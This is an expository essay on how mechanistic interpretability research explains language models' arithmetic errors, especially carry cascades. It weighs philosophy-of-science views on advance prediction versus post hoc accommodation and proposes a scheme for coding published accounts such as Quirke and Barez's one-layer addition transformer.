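# Predicting versus explaining arithmetic errors in interpretability research

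## How language models add numbers and where they go wrong

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks. It regularly uses arithmetic as a test case because sums are short, have one right answer, and are easy to generate in large numbers. The field has produced many *mechanism accounts* of arithmetic, which are claims about the internal computation a network uses to produce its answers. The same networks also get some sums wrong, and researchers can use these errors to check the accounts. Someone who knew how a network adds should be able to predict which sums it will get wrong, which is much harder than finding an explanation that fits the errors afterwards.

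The errors discussed here come mostly from fairly small models that have to answer immediately. The strongest models of late 2026 rarely make mistakes when they can work through the problem first. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested ten language models on 220 long sums and products, and the best model got 217 right.

### Tokens and the direction of writing

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and a language model takes in and puts out only these pieces, called *tokens*. Tokenizers differ in how they cut numbers. An older method, byte pair encoding, builds its vocabulary by merging the strings of characters that appear most often in a body of text, so it cuts numbers inconsistently. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gives the example of 710, which may have its own token while 711 does not.

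Developers have since adopted two more regular schemes. In the first, every digit is a token. Singh and Strouse list Google's PaLM, the first two generations of Meta's Llama, and Mistral as using it, and Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, add the Qwen models. In the second, every string of one, two or three digits has its own token, and the tokenizer splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the newer Llama models use this scheme. For models whose makers publish less, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, inferred the scheme from how the token count grows with the length of a number. Claude Opus 4.1 appears to use three-digit tokens, and Gemini 2.5 appears to use single digits.

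*IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, explains that cutting numbers into tokens from the left makes a digit's place value depend on the number's length. The token 830 is worth 830,000 at the start of 830208 and 8,300,000 at the start of 8302080. The tokens of the operands may also fail to line up with the tokens of the answer. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the operands begin with the tokens 830 and 352, and the answer begins with 118, which starts one column further left.

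Singh and Strouse tested how much this matters by putting commas into the numbers, which makes the tokenizer split them from the right (8, 302, 080). On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as a hash sign, worked about as well as commas. Padding the prompt with extra spaces did not help, so the gain does not seem to come from the extra tokens themselves. These models date from March 2023, but accounts of mechanism still need to allow for some errors that depend more on where the tokenizer splits a number than on how hard the sum is.

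The model then writes its answer from left to right, one token at a time. Each token takes one *forward pass*, a single run of the input through all the network's layers, and is then added to the input for the next pass. Asked for 147 + 255, Llama-3 8B produces 402 as a single token, so one pass must determine all three digits. Mistral-7B writes 4, then 0, then 2, in three passes. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) concludes that the two kinds of model learn different tasks, since one needs the entire answer at once and the other only the next digit. An explanation that fits one kind may therefore not apply to the other.

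### Carries and carry cascades

Children learn to add in the opposite direction, from the units column leftwards. The columns here are numbered from the right, starting at 0. If the digits in column *i* add up to *t*ᵢ and the carry coming in is *c*ᵢ, then the digit to write is (*t*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ) mod 10, and the carry to pass on is (*t*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ)/10 rounded down. No carry comes into the units column, so *c*₀ = 0. *The Lookahead Limitation*, by Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, argues that language models take only one further column into account when they write a digit. The first two sums below are worked examples from that paper, and the third changes one digit of the second.

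| Sum | Units | Tens | Hundreds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 7 + 3 = 10: write 0, carry 1 | 4 + 9 + 1 = 14: write 4, carry 1 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 440 |
| 147 + 255 | 7 + 5 = 12: write 2, carry 1 | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10: write 0, carry 1 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 402 |
| 147 + 252 | 7 + 2 = 9: write 9, carry 0 | 4 + 5 + 0 = 9: write 9, carry 0 | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 | 399 |

In 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, so a 1 carries to the hundreds whatever the units digits are. This is an ordinary carry. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so they carry only if the units do. The units sum to 12, and the 1 carried from them raises the 9 to 10, which carries a 1 to the hundreds. A carry that passes in this way through one or more columns whose digits sum to 9 is a *carry cascade*. With no carry from the units, 147 + 252 = 399. Increasing 252 to 253 makes the units carry, which changes every digit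 of the answer and gives 400.

When two numbers are added, the carry is never more than 1. A column whose digits sum to 8 or less therefore never produces a carry, a column that sums to 10 or more always does, and a column that sums to 9 does only if it receives one. Ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits sum to 9, so in a random three-digit addition the hundreds digit depends on the units column about one time in ten. The units column produces a carry in 45% of those cases.

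Cascades can be longer. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the carry from the units passes through two columns that each sum to 9. Without that carry, as in 445 + 554 = 999, the answer has three digits instead of four, so even the length of the answer depends on the units. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) tests models on 32-digit additions and grades the problems by the longest unbroken run of columns that sum to 9.

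A model that writes from left to right with one-digit tokens has to write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402 before the tens and units digits. To get the 4 right reliably, it must resolve the whole chain of carries inside one forward pass. *Lookahead* is the number of columns to the right that a network takes into account when it writes a digit. The first digit of 147 + 293 needs a lookahead of one, that of 147 + 255 needs two, and that of 445 + 555 needs three. With three-digit tokens, the same difficulty arises at the boundary between tokens. In 200147 + 300853 = 501000, the model writes 501 before 000, but if the second number were 300852, the answer would be 500999 and the first token would have to be 500.

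Two changes of format avoid the conflict. One is to write numbers backwards. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) includes a task that puts the units first in both the operands and the answer, so the model writes digits in the same order that carries move. Each written digit also helps the model find the next one. When a column's digits sum to 9, for example, the written digit is 0 if a carry came in and passed to the next column, and 9 if there was no carry. The other change is to let the model write out its working. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses answers that go column by column from the right, with each line stating the digits, the incoming carry, the digit to write and the outgoing carry, so the model doesn't have to work out carries in advance. Cascade errors therefore occur mainly in models that answer directly, as when Bie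 and colleagues told the frontier models of 2025 to write only the answer and saw accuracy fall as the numbers grew.

### How researchers form a mechanism account

Nearly all of these networks are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which passes through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as containing attention heads, which mainly move information between positions, and an MLP block (a small network of its own), which transforms the information at a single position. Both add their output to the stream. The numbers computed along the way are called *activations*. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can read or replace one component's contribution at a time.

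A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. Baeumel and colleagues trained probes on 4,500 sums and tested them on 500 more to see which digits of the answer are readable just before the model writes the first one. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but probing alone cannot show whether the network uses it.

*Ablation* disables a component to see what the network can no longer do. The researcher replaces the component's activation with zero, with an average over many inputs, or with its value on another input. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of competing methods.

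In *activation patching*, the replacement comes from a carefully chosen second input. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan applied it to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023). They took two questions that differed only in the numbers, ran the first and stored the activations. Then they ran the second, replacing one component's activation with the stored one, and measured how far the probabilities shifted from the second question's answer towards the first's. Patching at the last position of the question had a large effect for attention in the middle layers and for the MLP blocks around layer 20.

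To find out what these components carried, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that share an answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The effect of the late MLP blocks fell sharply, while the effect of attention stayed much the same. They concluded that attention brings the operands to the end of the question and that the late MLP blocks compute the result from them. Decent causal evidence supports this account of where the computation happens, but the account doesn't identify which sums GPT-J will get wrong.

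These accounts often describe a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and their connections that is claimed to carry out the task. Researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and checking that the behaviour remains. Different circuits can pass this test for the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for one simple copying task and found that circuits with different parts did the same computation and were largely interchangeable.

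### Natural errors and induced errors

A *natural error* is a wrong answer that the intact network gives by itself, such as 302 for 147 + 255. It should be distinguished from an *induced error*, which is caused by an intervention such as ablation or patching. For example, Baeumel and colleagues ran Gemma-2 9B on 347 + 231, whose answer begins with 5, and patched in activations from 347 + 482, where the tens column produces a carry. The model shifted towards 6 as its first digit. This is good evidence that the patched neurons transmit the carry, but it doesn't show which sums Gemma-2 gets wrong without intervention.

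An account can do well on faithfulness and on induced errors and still fail to explain natural ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a circuit cannot explain why the full model gives a wrong answer on an input if the circuit gives the right answer there.

How much credit an account deserves for fitting natural errors depends on three things, the first of which is when the prediction was made. Suppose an account holds that some network has a lookahead of one. A researcher can then predict, before running the network, that it should get 147 + 293 right but may get 147 + 255 wrong. That is an *advance prediction*. A researcher who collected the failures first, noticed all the 9s among them and then proposed the short lookahead would be giving a *post hoc explanation*, in nearly the same words. It is less obvious than it may sound whether the order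 of events should affect the strength of the evidence.

Whether a prediction matched the result also depends on how the prediction is read. "147 + 255 will go wrong" could mean that the network fails on many similar sums, that it fails on this one, or that it answers exactly 302. The first, loosest reading could be true of a network even if the last, strictest one is false.

Correctly predicting a model's arithmetic errors may show little about how the model works. The column sums were enough to identify 147 + 255 as the harder problem, without examining any network. A prediction made only from the structure of the task is a *task-only baseline*, and an account of a model's internals has to beat it before its success is much evidence about those internals. Arithmetic is also unusually easy to make predictions about because the right answer to every untested sum is available in advance, whereas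 most of what people would like to predict about a language model's behaviour has no such answer key.

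## What counts as predicting an error in advance

Someone predicts errors in advance when they derive, from an account of a network's mechanism, which inputs the network will get wrong, before knowing its results on those inputs. A hunch that long sums are hard does not qualify, even if it is right, because it does not follow from any claim about the network's computation. A correct derivation made after seeing the results does not qualify either, though it may still be good evidence for the account.

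Researchers also use "predict" in looser senses. They may mean that they made the prediction before observing the errors, that they built the account without using the error data, that they fitted no parameter to the errors, or that they tested the account on held-out inputs. These conditions often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

### Four conditions that come apart

Suppose that, on one account, a network looks only one column ahead for a carry and assumes there is none whenever that column sums to 9. The account implies that the network will answer 302 to 147 + 255. The prediction precedes the result if someone wrote down 302 before anyone ran the sum. This condition depends only on dates, so a lucky guess can satisfy it, and so can a guess by a researcher who has read that a similar network failed on similar sums.

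Evidence has *use-novelty* if nobody used it to build the account, however old it is. Suppose researchers work out a network's lookahead by ablating components on sums the network gets right. A table of the network's failures is then use-novel evidence for their account, even if another group published it two years earlier.

Fitting a parameter is one way of using the error data. Suppose the account doesn't specify the share *g* of sums with tens digits adding to 9 in which the network predicts a carry from the units. The units produce a carry in 45% of such sums, so the network gets the hundreds digit wrong in 0.45(1 − *g*) + 0.55*g* of them. A researcher who observes an error rate of 47% can set *g* to 0.2, and the account then matches that rate automatically. Researchers can also use error data without fitting a parameter, for instance by trying five accounts and keeping the one that matches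 the failures.

It is standard practice in machine learning to set some inputs aside, build or fit on the rest, and score on the held-out inputs, as Baeumel and colleagues did with their probes. This guards against a probe that has merely memorised particular sums. It does much less to guard against a researcher who has already seen the pattern of errors. Someone who reads thousands of answers, notices many 9s among the failures and concludes that sums with 9s fail will also do well on the held-out sums, because they come from the same source and contain the same kind of failure.

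### The argument that timing matters

Philosophers of science have long debated which of these conditions gives a successful prediction its weight. In the 1840s William Whewell held that a theory cannot correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines *predictivism* as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theorist already had the evidence and made the theory fit, which is called *accommodation*.

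Intuitions conflict about whether a hypothesis must come before the facts that support it. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, recalls the bombing of the World Trade Center in 1993. Within a day, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility, but few people gave them much credit because they rang after the first news reports. Less than a week later, investigators used an identification number on a piece of the van's chassis to name the man who had rented it. Their hypothesis was good even though they had also fitted it to facts they already knew.

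*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) gives the example that best supports predictivism. Someone watches 99 tosses of an ordinary coin, reads the results back, and adds that toss 100 will be heads. Most people give heads a probability of about one half. Someone else writes down all 100 results before the first toss, with heads for toss 100, and the first 99 come out as written. Most people are then nearly certain that toss 100 will be heads. Both people assert the same sequence, and the same 99 results support it, but the second person predicted those results while the first accommodated them.

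Suppose you initially give the second subject one chance in a billion billion of having a reliable method. A guesser would get 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so after 99 correct predictions the odds favour a reliable method by more than 600 billion to one. The first subject's 99 correct answers don't change the odds at all, because a guesser can read back known results just as accurately.

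Maher thinks that scientists reason in this way too. Mendeleyev's periodic table of 1871 contained 62 elements, and he described three more that nobody had found. Chemists were sceptical until two of the three, gallium and scandium, were found and matched his descriptions. They then confidently expected the third. Two more elements added little to the evidence from the first 62, so Maher concludes that chemists were impressed because Mendeleyev had predicted them. Historians and philosophers still disagree about this case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Scerri and John Worrall studied the episode in detail and denied that the order of events mattered much.

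In Maher's proof, timing matters indirectly. A successful prediction raises the probability that the method behind the hypothesis is reliable, which in turn raises the probability of the hypothesis. If we were already sure that the method was reliable, or that it was guesswork, learning that the evidence came later would normally add nothing. Maher also gives conditions under which the thesis fails. For example, if the experimenter asks for advance predictions only when toss 100 has landed tails, a run of 99 successful predictions can count against heads on that toss.

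The difference between the two subjects in the coin case nearly disappears in Marc Lange's version, where the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. Anyone would then expect the pattern to continue on toss 100, whether the subject predicted the run or watched it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lange's explanation is that a random-looking sequence seems to be a set of unconnected facts until someone's success in predicting it persuades us that something connects them. In an alternating sequence, the connection is already visible. The same reasoning applies to arithmetic errors. If a researcher gives a separate explanation for each of fifty failing sums, readers have little reason to trust the fifty-first explanation, but if one rule covers all fifty, it matters less that the researcher found it after seeing the errors.

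Roger White goes furthest towards making the history of a theory matter in itself. He compares a theorist whose theory fits some fact to an archer who hits a target. The fit is evidence that her way of choosing theories is well aimed at the truth, unless we know that she designed the theory to fit. White adds that nobody can fully inspect how reliable scientists' methods and judgements are, so a record of hits stays informative even for someone who has all the scientific community's evidence. This seems right, and it means that a correct advance prediction of errors gives some credit to the method that produced the account, such as activation patching, as well as to the account itself. The method gets that credit because the prediction is evidence of good aim, not because of the date alone.

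### Timing as a sign of something else

In 1921, John Maynard Keynes gave the simplest argument that proposing a hypothesis before seeing the data does not in itself add support for it. People who do so usually have some other reason for the hypothesis, while people who tailor one to the data often don't. The extra support comes from that other reason.

Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, argues that the real problem with accommodation is that it is so often ad hoc. His example is the creationist who, following Gosse, holds that God made the world in 4004 BC with fossil-like patterns already in the rocks. This version entails everything in the fossil record but gains no support from it, because its supporters took each detail from the rocks and wrote it into the theory. Whether the evidence was known before the theory does not matter. Astronomers knew about the drift in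 Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, and it still strongly supports the theory because Einstein did not use it to construct the theory.

Worrall accepts using data to fill in a theory. The wave theory of light, for example, does not specify the wavelength λ of light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can shine the light through two slits a distance *d* apart, measure the distance *X* from the central bright fringe to the next one on a screen at distance *D*, and calculate λ = *dX*/√(*X*² + *D*²). The theory completed with this value entails the measured *X*. In Worrall's view, the measurement gives the wave theory itself no support, and it supports the completed theory only if something else supports the wave theory. Once the wavelength is fixed, a single-slit experiment tests the completed theory.

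In the addition example, the researcher uses the observed error rate of 47% to set *g* to 0.2, so that rate cannot also test the value of *g*. It does test the claim that the lookahead is one, because every value of *g* from 0 to 1 gives an error rate between 45% and 55%. If the observed rate had been 10%, the account would have failed for any value of *g*. A more flexible account, with a separate guessing rate for every pair of digits, could have fit far more outcomes, so a match would be weaker evidence for it.

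Alan Musgrave objected that use-novelty makes evidence depend on biography. If two scientists reach the same theory by different routes, the same fact might support it for one of them and not for the other. Worrall's mature answer is that the fact counts in full if the theorist did not *need* it to construct the theory, even if she used it. This version is much easier to apply to published work, because a reader doesn't have to find out what data the researchers had seen. The reader can remove the error data from the argument and check whether the prediction still follows from the rest. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall applies the same view to Maher's account, which he argues reveals no scientifically significant way in which time order counts.

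Hitchcock and Sober (2004) give a different diagnosis in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. Real data contain noise, and a theory that fits the noise will do worse on new data. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against this. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory on the first part and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If we can see both theories, we can score each with Akaike's criterion, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the theory's best-fitting version gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. An account of errors with one parameter and a log-probability of −310 scores −311. A rival with nine parameters fits slightly better, at −305, but scores lower, at −314. Once we have the scores, it no longer matters who predicted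 what. But if we don't know which theories they proposed or how they built them, Penny's success is a sign that she did not overfit.

Interpretability researchers make choices when they explain a mechanism, such as which attention heads to put in the circuit, what counts as a large effect and which prompts to study. It is often hard to say how many adjustable parameters these choices amount to. When nobody can count the parameters, a successful prediction on new inputs is a reasonable substitute for the count.

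Mayo replaces novelty with *severity*. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the results and very probably would not have fitted them so well if it were false. Ronald Giere had argued that facts a scientist builds into a hypothesis cannot support it, because they have no chance of refuting it. Mayo answers that this confuses the probability that some hypothesis will pass with the probability that a false one will. When researchers build a hypothesis to fit the data, some hypothesis is certain to pass, but that does not mean a false one would. If she averages her students' test scores and gets 1121, the hypothesis that the average is 1121 comes entirely from the data, and no further test could support it better. A pollster who finds 45% approval in a sample and reports 42–48% for the country also bases the estimate on the data, but the method gives a false interval only about one time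 in twenty.

The same set of wrong answers can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. If a network gets 470 out of 1,000 carry cascades wrong, that is excellent evidence that it fails on between 44% and 50% of such sums, but much weaker evidence that it fails *because* its lookahead is one. A network that reads every column but often loses track of carries might fail at the same rate.

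Eric Barnes focuses on a scientist's basis for endorsing a theory, not on how anyone constructed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, he holds that a credible scientist who backs a theory before the evidence is in must have background reasons for doing so, and that the theory's success also confirms those reasons. The more firmly she backs the theory, the more strongly she predicts its consequences. A researcher who suggests ten possible failure patterns and later points to the one that occurred has not endorsed any of them very strongly.

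Early prediction also has a drawback. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that data are less likely to be fabricated or manipulated when the theory comes after the data, because whoever collected them had no prediction to confirm. Fabrication is a small worry in arithmetic, where anyone with access to the model can rerun the sums. Selective reporting is a bigger worry, because someone who expects failures on carry cascades can try several prompt formats and report the one in which the failures appear.

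On balance, the stronger argument is that timing is a sign of use-novelty. Evidence is use-novel, in Worrall's sense, if the derivation did not need it. Use-novelty matters most, and severity explains why it does and when it can be waived. Dates are useful because they are public, whereas how a research group arrived at its account usually isn't.

### Hypotheses formed after the results

Psychologists use the term HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known" (Kerr, 1998), for presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as though it had preceded them. The harm is easiest to see when there are many hypotheses to choose from. Suppose a researcher checks twenty features of sums, such as repeated digits or a 7 in the units place, and none of them is related to the errors. If each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, and the checks are independent, there is a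 64% chance that at least one will. If a paper reports only a feature that looks significant and presents it as a prediction, the prediction will appear to have succeeded.

*When Does HARKing Hurt* distinguishes this from two related practices. In one, researchers search the literature after seeing their results and present a hypothesis they find there as their own starting point. In the other, they leave out hypotheses they held beforehand that failed. This omission matters a good deal for any count of successful predictions, because the failures are left out. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, disputed twelve harms that Kerr had suggested. Even so, people who think that timing is only a sign have reason to object to faking it. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who falsely claims to have predicted data she already had, and the natural complaint is that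 she claims more support than she has.

The usual remedy is *preregistration*, in which researchers publish a dated description of their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Readers can then see which hypotheses came first and which ones failed. This works well when data are slow to collect, as in a clinical trial, which takes months and can't be run secretly beforehand. But a language model answers a thousand sums in minutes, so a researcher can run them, look at the errors and then register a prediction. The date proves that the prediction came before the published run, but not that the researcher hadn't already seen the results.

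To avoid this problem, a group can give its predictions to outsiders who choose the test sums themselves. Better still, it can make predictions for a network that has not been trained yet, such as one that someone else will train from a new random start. This tests the stronger claim that the group's account also holds for the new network, but a failure would not show whether the account was wrong about the original network or only failed to carry over.

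### Three hard cases

Suppose the network with a lookahead of one never guesses a carry and makes no other mistakes. The probabilities of the column sums then imply that its accuracy on random additions falls by just under 5% with each extra digit. A researcher derives this curve, which has no adjustable parameters, and finds that it closely matches a plot in an older paper. The results were already known, so this isn't an advance prediction, but it may be nearly as good if the derivation doesn't depend on the plot.

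It can be hard to tell whether that proviso is met. Worrall and Giere considered a similar case, Fresnel's wave theory of diffraction and the fringes at a straight edge, which physicists already knew about. Worrall counted the fringes as evidence because Fresnel had not used them to build his theory. Giere disagreed, arguing that they had constrained Fresnel from the start because he was unwilling to consider any model that got them wrong. Mayo thinks the prize committee that judged Fresnel's work cared instead about how closely the theory fit, which was to within a hundredth of a millimetre in 115 of 125 measurements. The curve deserves credit on similar grounds if it matches closely at many lengths and a reader who had the mechanism but not the plot would have drawn the same curve.

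Suppose one group reports that models fail on carry cascades. A second group generates 10,000 new cascades, proposes an account on which they should be hard, and finds that models fail on them. The second group made its prediction before the test, nobody had run these sums, and it fitted no parameters. Yet anyone who had read the earlier paper would have expected the result without any account of the network. The *kind* of input needs to be new, because new examples of a known kind mostly show that the earlier finding replicates. The second group can still make an advance prediction if its account implies something the first group never measured, such as which wrong digit the model will write.

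A probe that flags errors by reading the model's activations on an input detects errors rather than predicting them in advance. It can flag an error before the model has written a digit, even on a sum that wasn't in the training data, but it needs the model to process the sum first. It can't judge 147 + 255 from the sum alone. Researchers also fitted all of its parameters to observed errors by training it on examples of right and wrong answers. The probe becomes part of an advance prediction only if researchers can work out, from an account of how the model does arithmetic, which sums will produce the activations that trigger it.

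### A scheme for coding accounts

Five classes are enough to sort accounts of a mechanism by how they relate to natural errors. All the examples use a network that answers 302 to 147 + 255.

| Class | What the researchers did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Derived, then tested on inputs not yet run | Worked out from the account which inputs should fail, then ran inputs of a kind for which they knew no results | They infer a lookahead of one from ablations, list the sums that should fail, and run them |
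| Derived, then tested on data already known | Made the same derivation without needing the error data, then compared it with existing results | They compare the list with an error table from an earlier paper |
| Fitted to observed errors | Set a parameter, or chose between accounts, so as to match the errors | They try lookaheads of one, two and three and keep the best match |
| Explained afterwards | Used the account to make sense of particular errors, without deriving which others should occur | They see 302 and point out that a carry is missing |
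| Silent on natural errors | Made no claim about the intact network's wrong answers | They show which layers compute the sum |

A paper can make several claims about errors, so each claim gets its own code, and the account takes the highest class in the table that any of its claims reaches. If the order of events is unclear from the paper, the claim goes into the lowest class it might belong to. An account that covers only induced errors counts as silent, however good its ablations are.

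A fitted account still counts as fitted if it is tested on held-out inputs of the same kind as those used for fitting. This applies to the trained probe and to the account that one group built around a weakness taken from someone else's paper. If that group had derived the weakness independently, its new cascades would count as data already known. Following Worrall's single-slit example, a fitted account can move to a higher class if researchers freeze its parameters and derive failures on a different kind of input. Someone who sets *g* from three-digit sums and then correctly predicts the errors on subtraction has made an advance prediction about subtraction.

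A second code records whether the account rests on the model's internals (ablation, patching, probes and weights) or on its behaviour (answers and accuracy figures). A researcher can infer a lookahead of one just by studying which sums go wrong. An account based only on behaviour can therefore predict errors in advance, but the success of those predictions doesn't show that looking inside the network helped.

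The last code records whether the prediction specifies which inputs will fail, the rate of failure, or the exact wrong answer. An account that gives the network's answer to every sum also identifies which sums fail, and that list determines the failure rate.

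## Accounts that derived failing inputs from a mechanism

Very few accounts of arithmetic could plausibly belong to the top class, in which researchers derive the failing inputs before testing the model on them. The two strongest candidates both concern carry cascades, one in a tiny network that only does addition and the other in pretrained language models. The word "predict" has several meanings in this work, so each claim needs to be checked against the order in which the researchers did the work.

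### A one-layer network that adds

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. The model produced a six-digit answer from left to right, one digit per token. Training covered about 1.8 million of the ten billion possible sums, so the model could not simply have memorised the answers.

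Quirke and Barez first split addition into steps that any correct method has to cover. *Base add* sums the two digits in a column and keeps only the last digit, so 7 + 5 gives 2. *Make carry* records whether the column sums to 10 or more, and *make sum 9* records whether it sums to exactly 9. Two compound steps link the columns. One adds in a carry from the right, and the other passes a carry through a column that sums to 9. They called this last step the most complex, and noted that 555 + 445 needs it several times in a row, from right to left.

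The network's attention pattern suggested how it combines these steps. To find the thousands digit, one head does the base add on the thousands column. Another head checks whether the hundreds column produces a carry, sums to 9 or does neither, and the remaining head checks whether the tens column produces a carry. That leaves 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez think the MLP block memorises the right digit for each, though they did not test this. Ablating the base-add head raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. (Loss is high when the network gives the right digit a low probability.)

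They also wrote the algorithm out as pseudocode. For each digit of the answer, it adds the two digits in that column, plus 1 if the next column to the right sums to at least 10, or if that next column sums to exactly 9 and the one after it sums to at least 10. It then keeps the last digit of the result. The network therefore uses only the next two columns to the right to determine the carry.

For 45 + 55, the hundreds column is empty, the tens sum to 9 and the units to 10, so the pseudocode carries a 1 into the hundreds and correctly gives 100. (This assumes that the units column counts as a source of carries for the tens. A stricter reading of one line would give 190.) It goes wrong on 445 + 555:

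| Digit | Sum of its own column | Next column | Column after that | Pseudocode writes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

Quirke and Barez's pseudocode gives 0000 instead of 1000 for a sum in which a carry starts in the units and passes through two columns that each sum to 9, because it calculates the thousands digit without checking the units. The pseudocode gives an exact answer for each of the ten billion sums, but Quirke and Barez never compared the network's wrong answers with it, so the paper doesn't show whether the network actually outputs 0000.

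### What "predicted by analysis" refers to

In their introduction, Quirke and Barez write that "a rare use case with high loss was predicted by analysis" and that experiments then proved it existed. The body of the paper is less clear that the prediction came first. It starts with the list of steps, which already marks cascades as the hard case. Quirke and Barez then sort the training sums into three groups by the steps each sum requires and plot the loss for each group. The curve for sums that need the sum-9 step is much noisier than the others, and they report low loss on simple cases such as 45 + 55 but high loss on cascades such as 445 + 555. They explain what the three heads do only after this, and then say that the algorithm explains the behaviour they had observed, including the cascades.

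I don't see a reading of the paper in which a claim about the mechanism clearly came before the failures. If the "analysis" is the list of steps, the prediction did come first, but it follows from how addition works and requires no knowledge of any network. If it is the three-head algorithm, it is a claim about mechanism, but the plot already showed the failures by then.

This account could reasonably be classed as "derived, then tested on data already known", because someone who had seen only the attention pattern could have worked out that the network reads three columns and must therefore fail on 445 + 555. However, the evidence for what the two minor heads do is fairly thin, and the losses may have informed that interpretation. An unclear case goes into the lowest class it might belong to, so this one counts as explained afterwards.

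The published figures on cascades also provide less evidence than the claim suggests. Quirke and Barez wrote more than a hundred test sums by hand, including cascades such as 81818 + 18182, but they used them to study ablations. In their table of final losses, sums that need the sum-9 step have the lowest loss of the three groups, under 0.001. The table pools simple cases with cascades, and they call figures at this level of detail not very informative. The losses for individual digits also look odd. The tens digit has the highest loss, 0.046, although the pseudocode always gets it right, while the two leftmost digits, which the pseudocode can get wrong, have losses below 0.001. Each batch contained only 64 sums, so the last batches might have lacked rare cases.

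Quirke and Barez also trained a second one-layer network with a different random start and optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. It too handled simple cases and failed on cascades. They present this as evidence that both networks learned the same algorithm. They could have predicted the result in advance, but they don't report doing so.

### Training the failures away

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained small networks, looked at the sums the networks got wrong, and then added many more such cases to the training data. These cases made up 60 per cent of the new data. To produce cascading carries, they changed some of the digits in one number so that those columns summed to 9.

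More cascades made a one-layer network train faster but did not reduce its loss, and extra attention heads did not help either. The smallest design that worked had two layers with three heads each. This result fits the 2023 paper's suggestion that the one-layer network lacked the capacity to handle cascades accurately, and it supports that suggestion better than the original loss curves did.

The study covers 46 networks: 16 that add, 7 that subtract and 23 that do both, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. On a million test questions each, 29 of the networks got fewer than ten wrong, which the study describes as 99.999% accuracy. In its new account, the network labels each column as producing a carry, producing none or, if it sums to 9, uncertain. It then settles each uncertain column using the columns to its right.

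An automated search found the same set of sub-tasks, in an order the algorithm allows, in all 27 accurate networks that can add. Activation patching on four of the networks changed only the carry that decided a digit, and only that digit changed. These results are much stronger evidence about the mechanism than the 2023 paper had.

The account doesn't help predict natural errors, because its algorithm doesn't make any. A version in ordinary computer code did a million additions without a mistake. The account therefore can't be used to identify which sums a 14-digit network got wrong when it failed on 199 in a million, or to explain why one 11-digit network that adds and subtracts failed on 11,066 additions in a million. I code it as silent on the natural errors of the finished networks. I code the cascade failures of the early networks as explained afterwards, because the authors found those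 failures before explaining them.

The paper suggests that, in a network that does both operations, part of the computation predicts the sign of the answer from the first digit alone. An 8 or a 9 makes a positive answer more likely, but the paper notes that this heuristic is sometimes wrong. This remark could have led to the prediction that subtractions such as 812345 − 954321, which start with a high digit but have a negative answer, should fail unusually often.

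The follow-up also describes the old one-layer network differently. The correct answer to 555 + 446 is 1001. The 2023 pseudocode gives 0001, but Quirke and colleagues say the network answers 0901. That answer would come from a network with a lookahead of one, which adds a carry generated in the next column but ignores a carry passed along by a column whose digits sum to 9.

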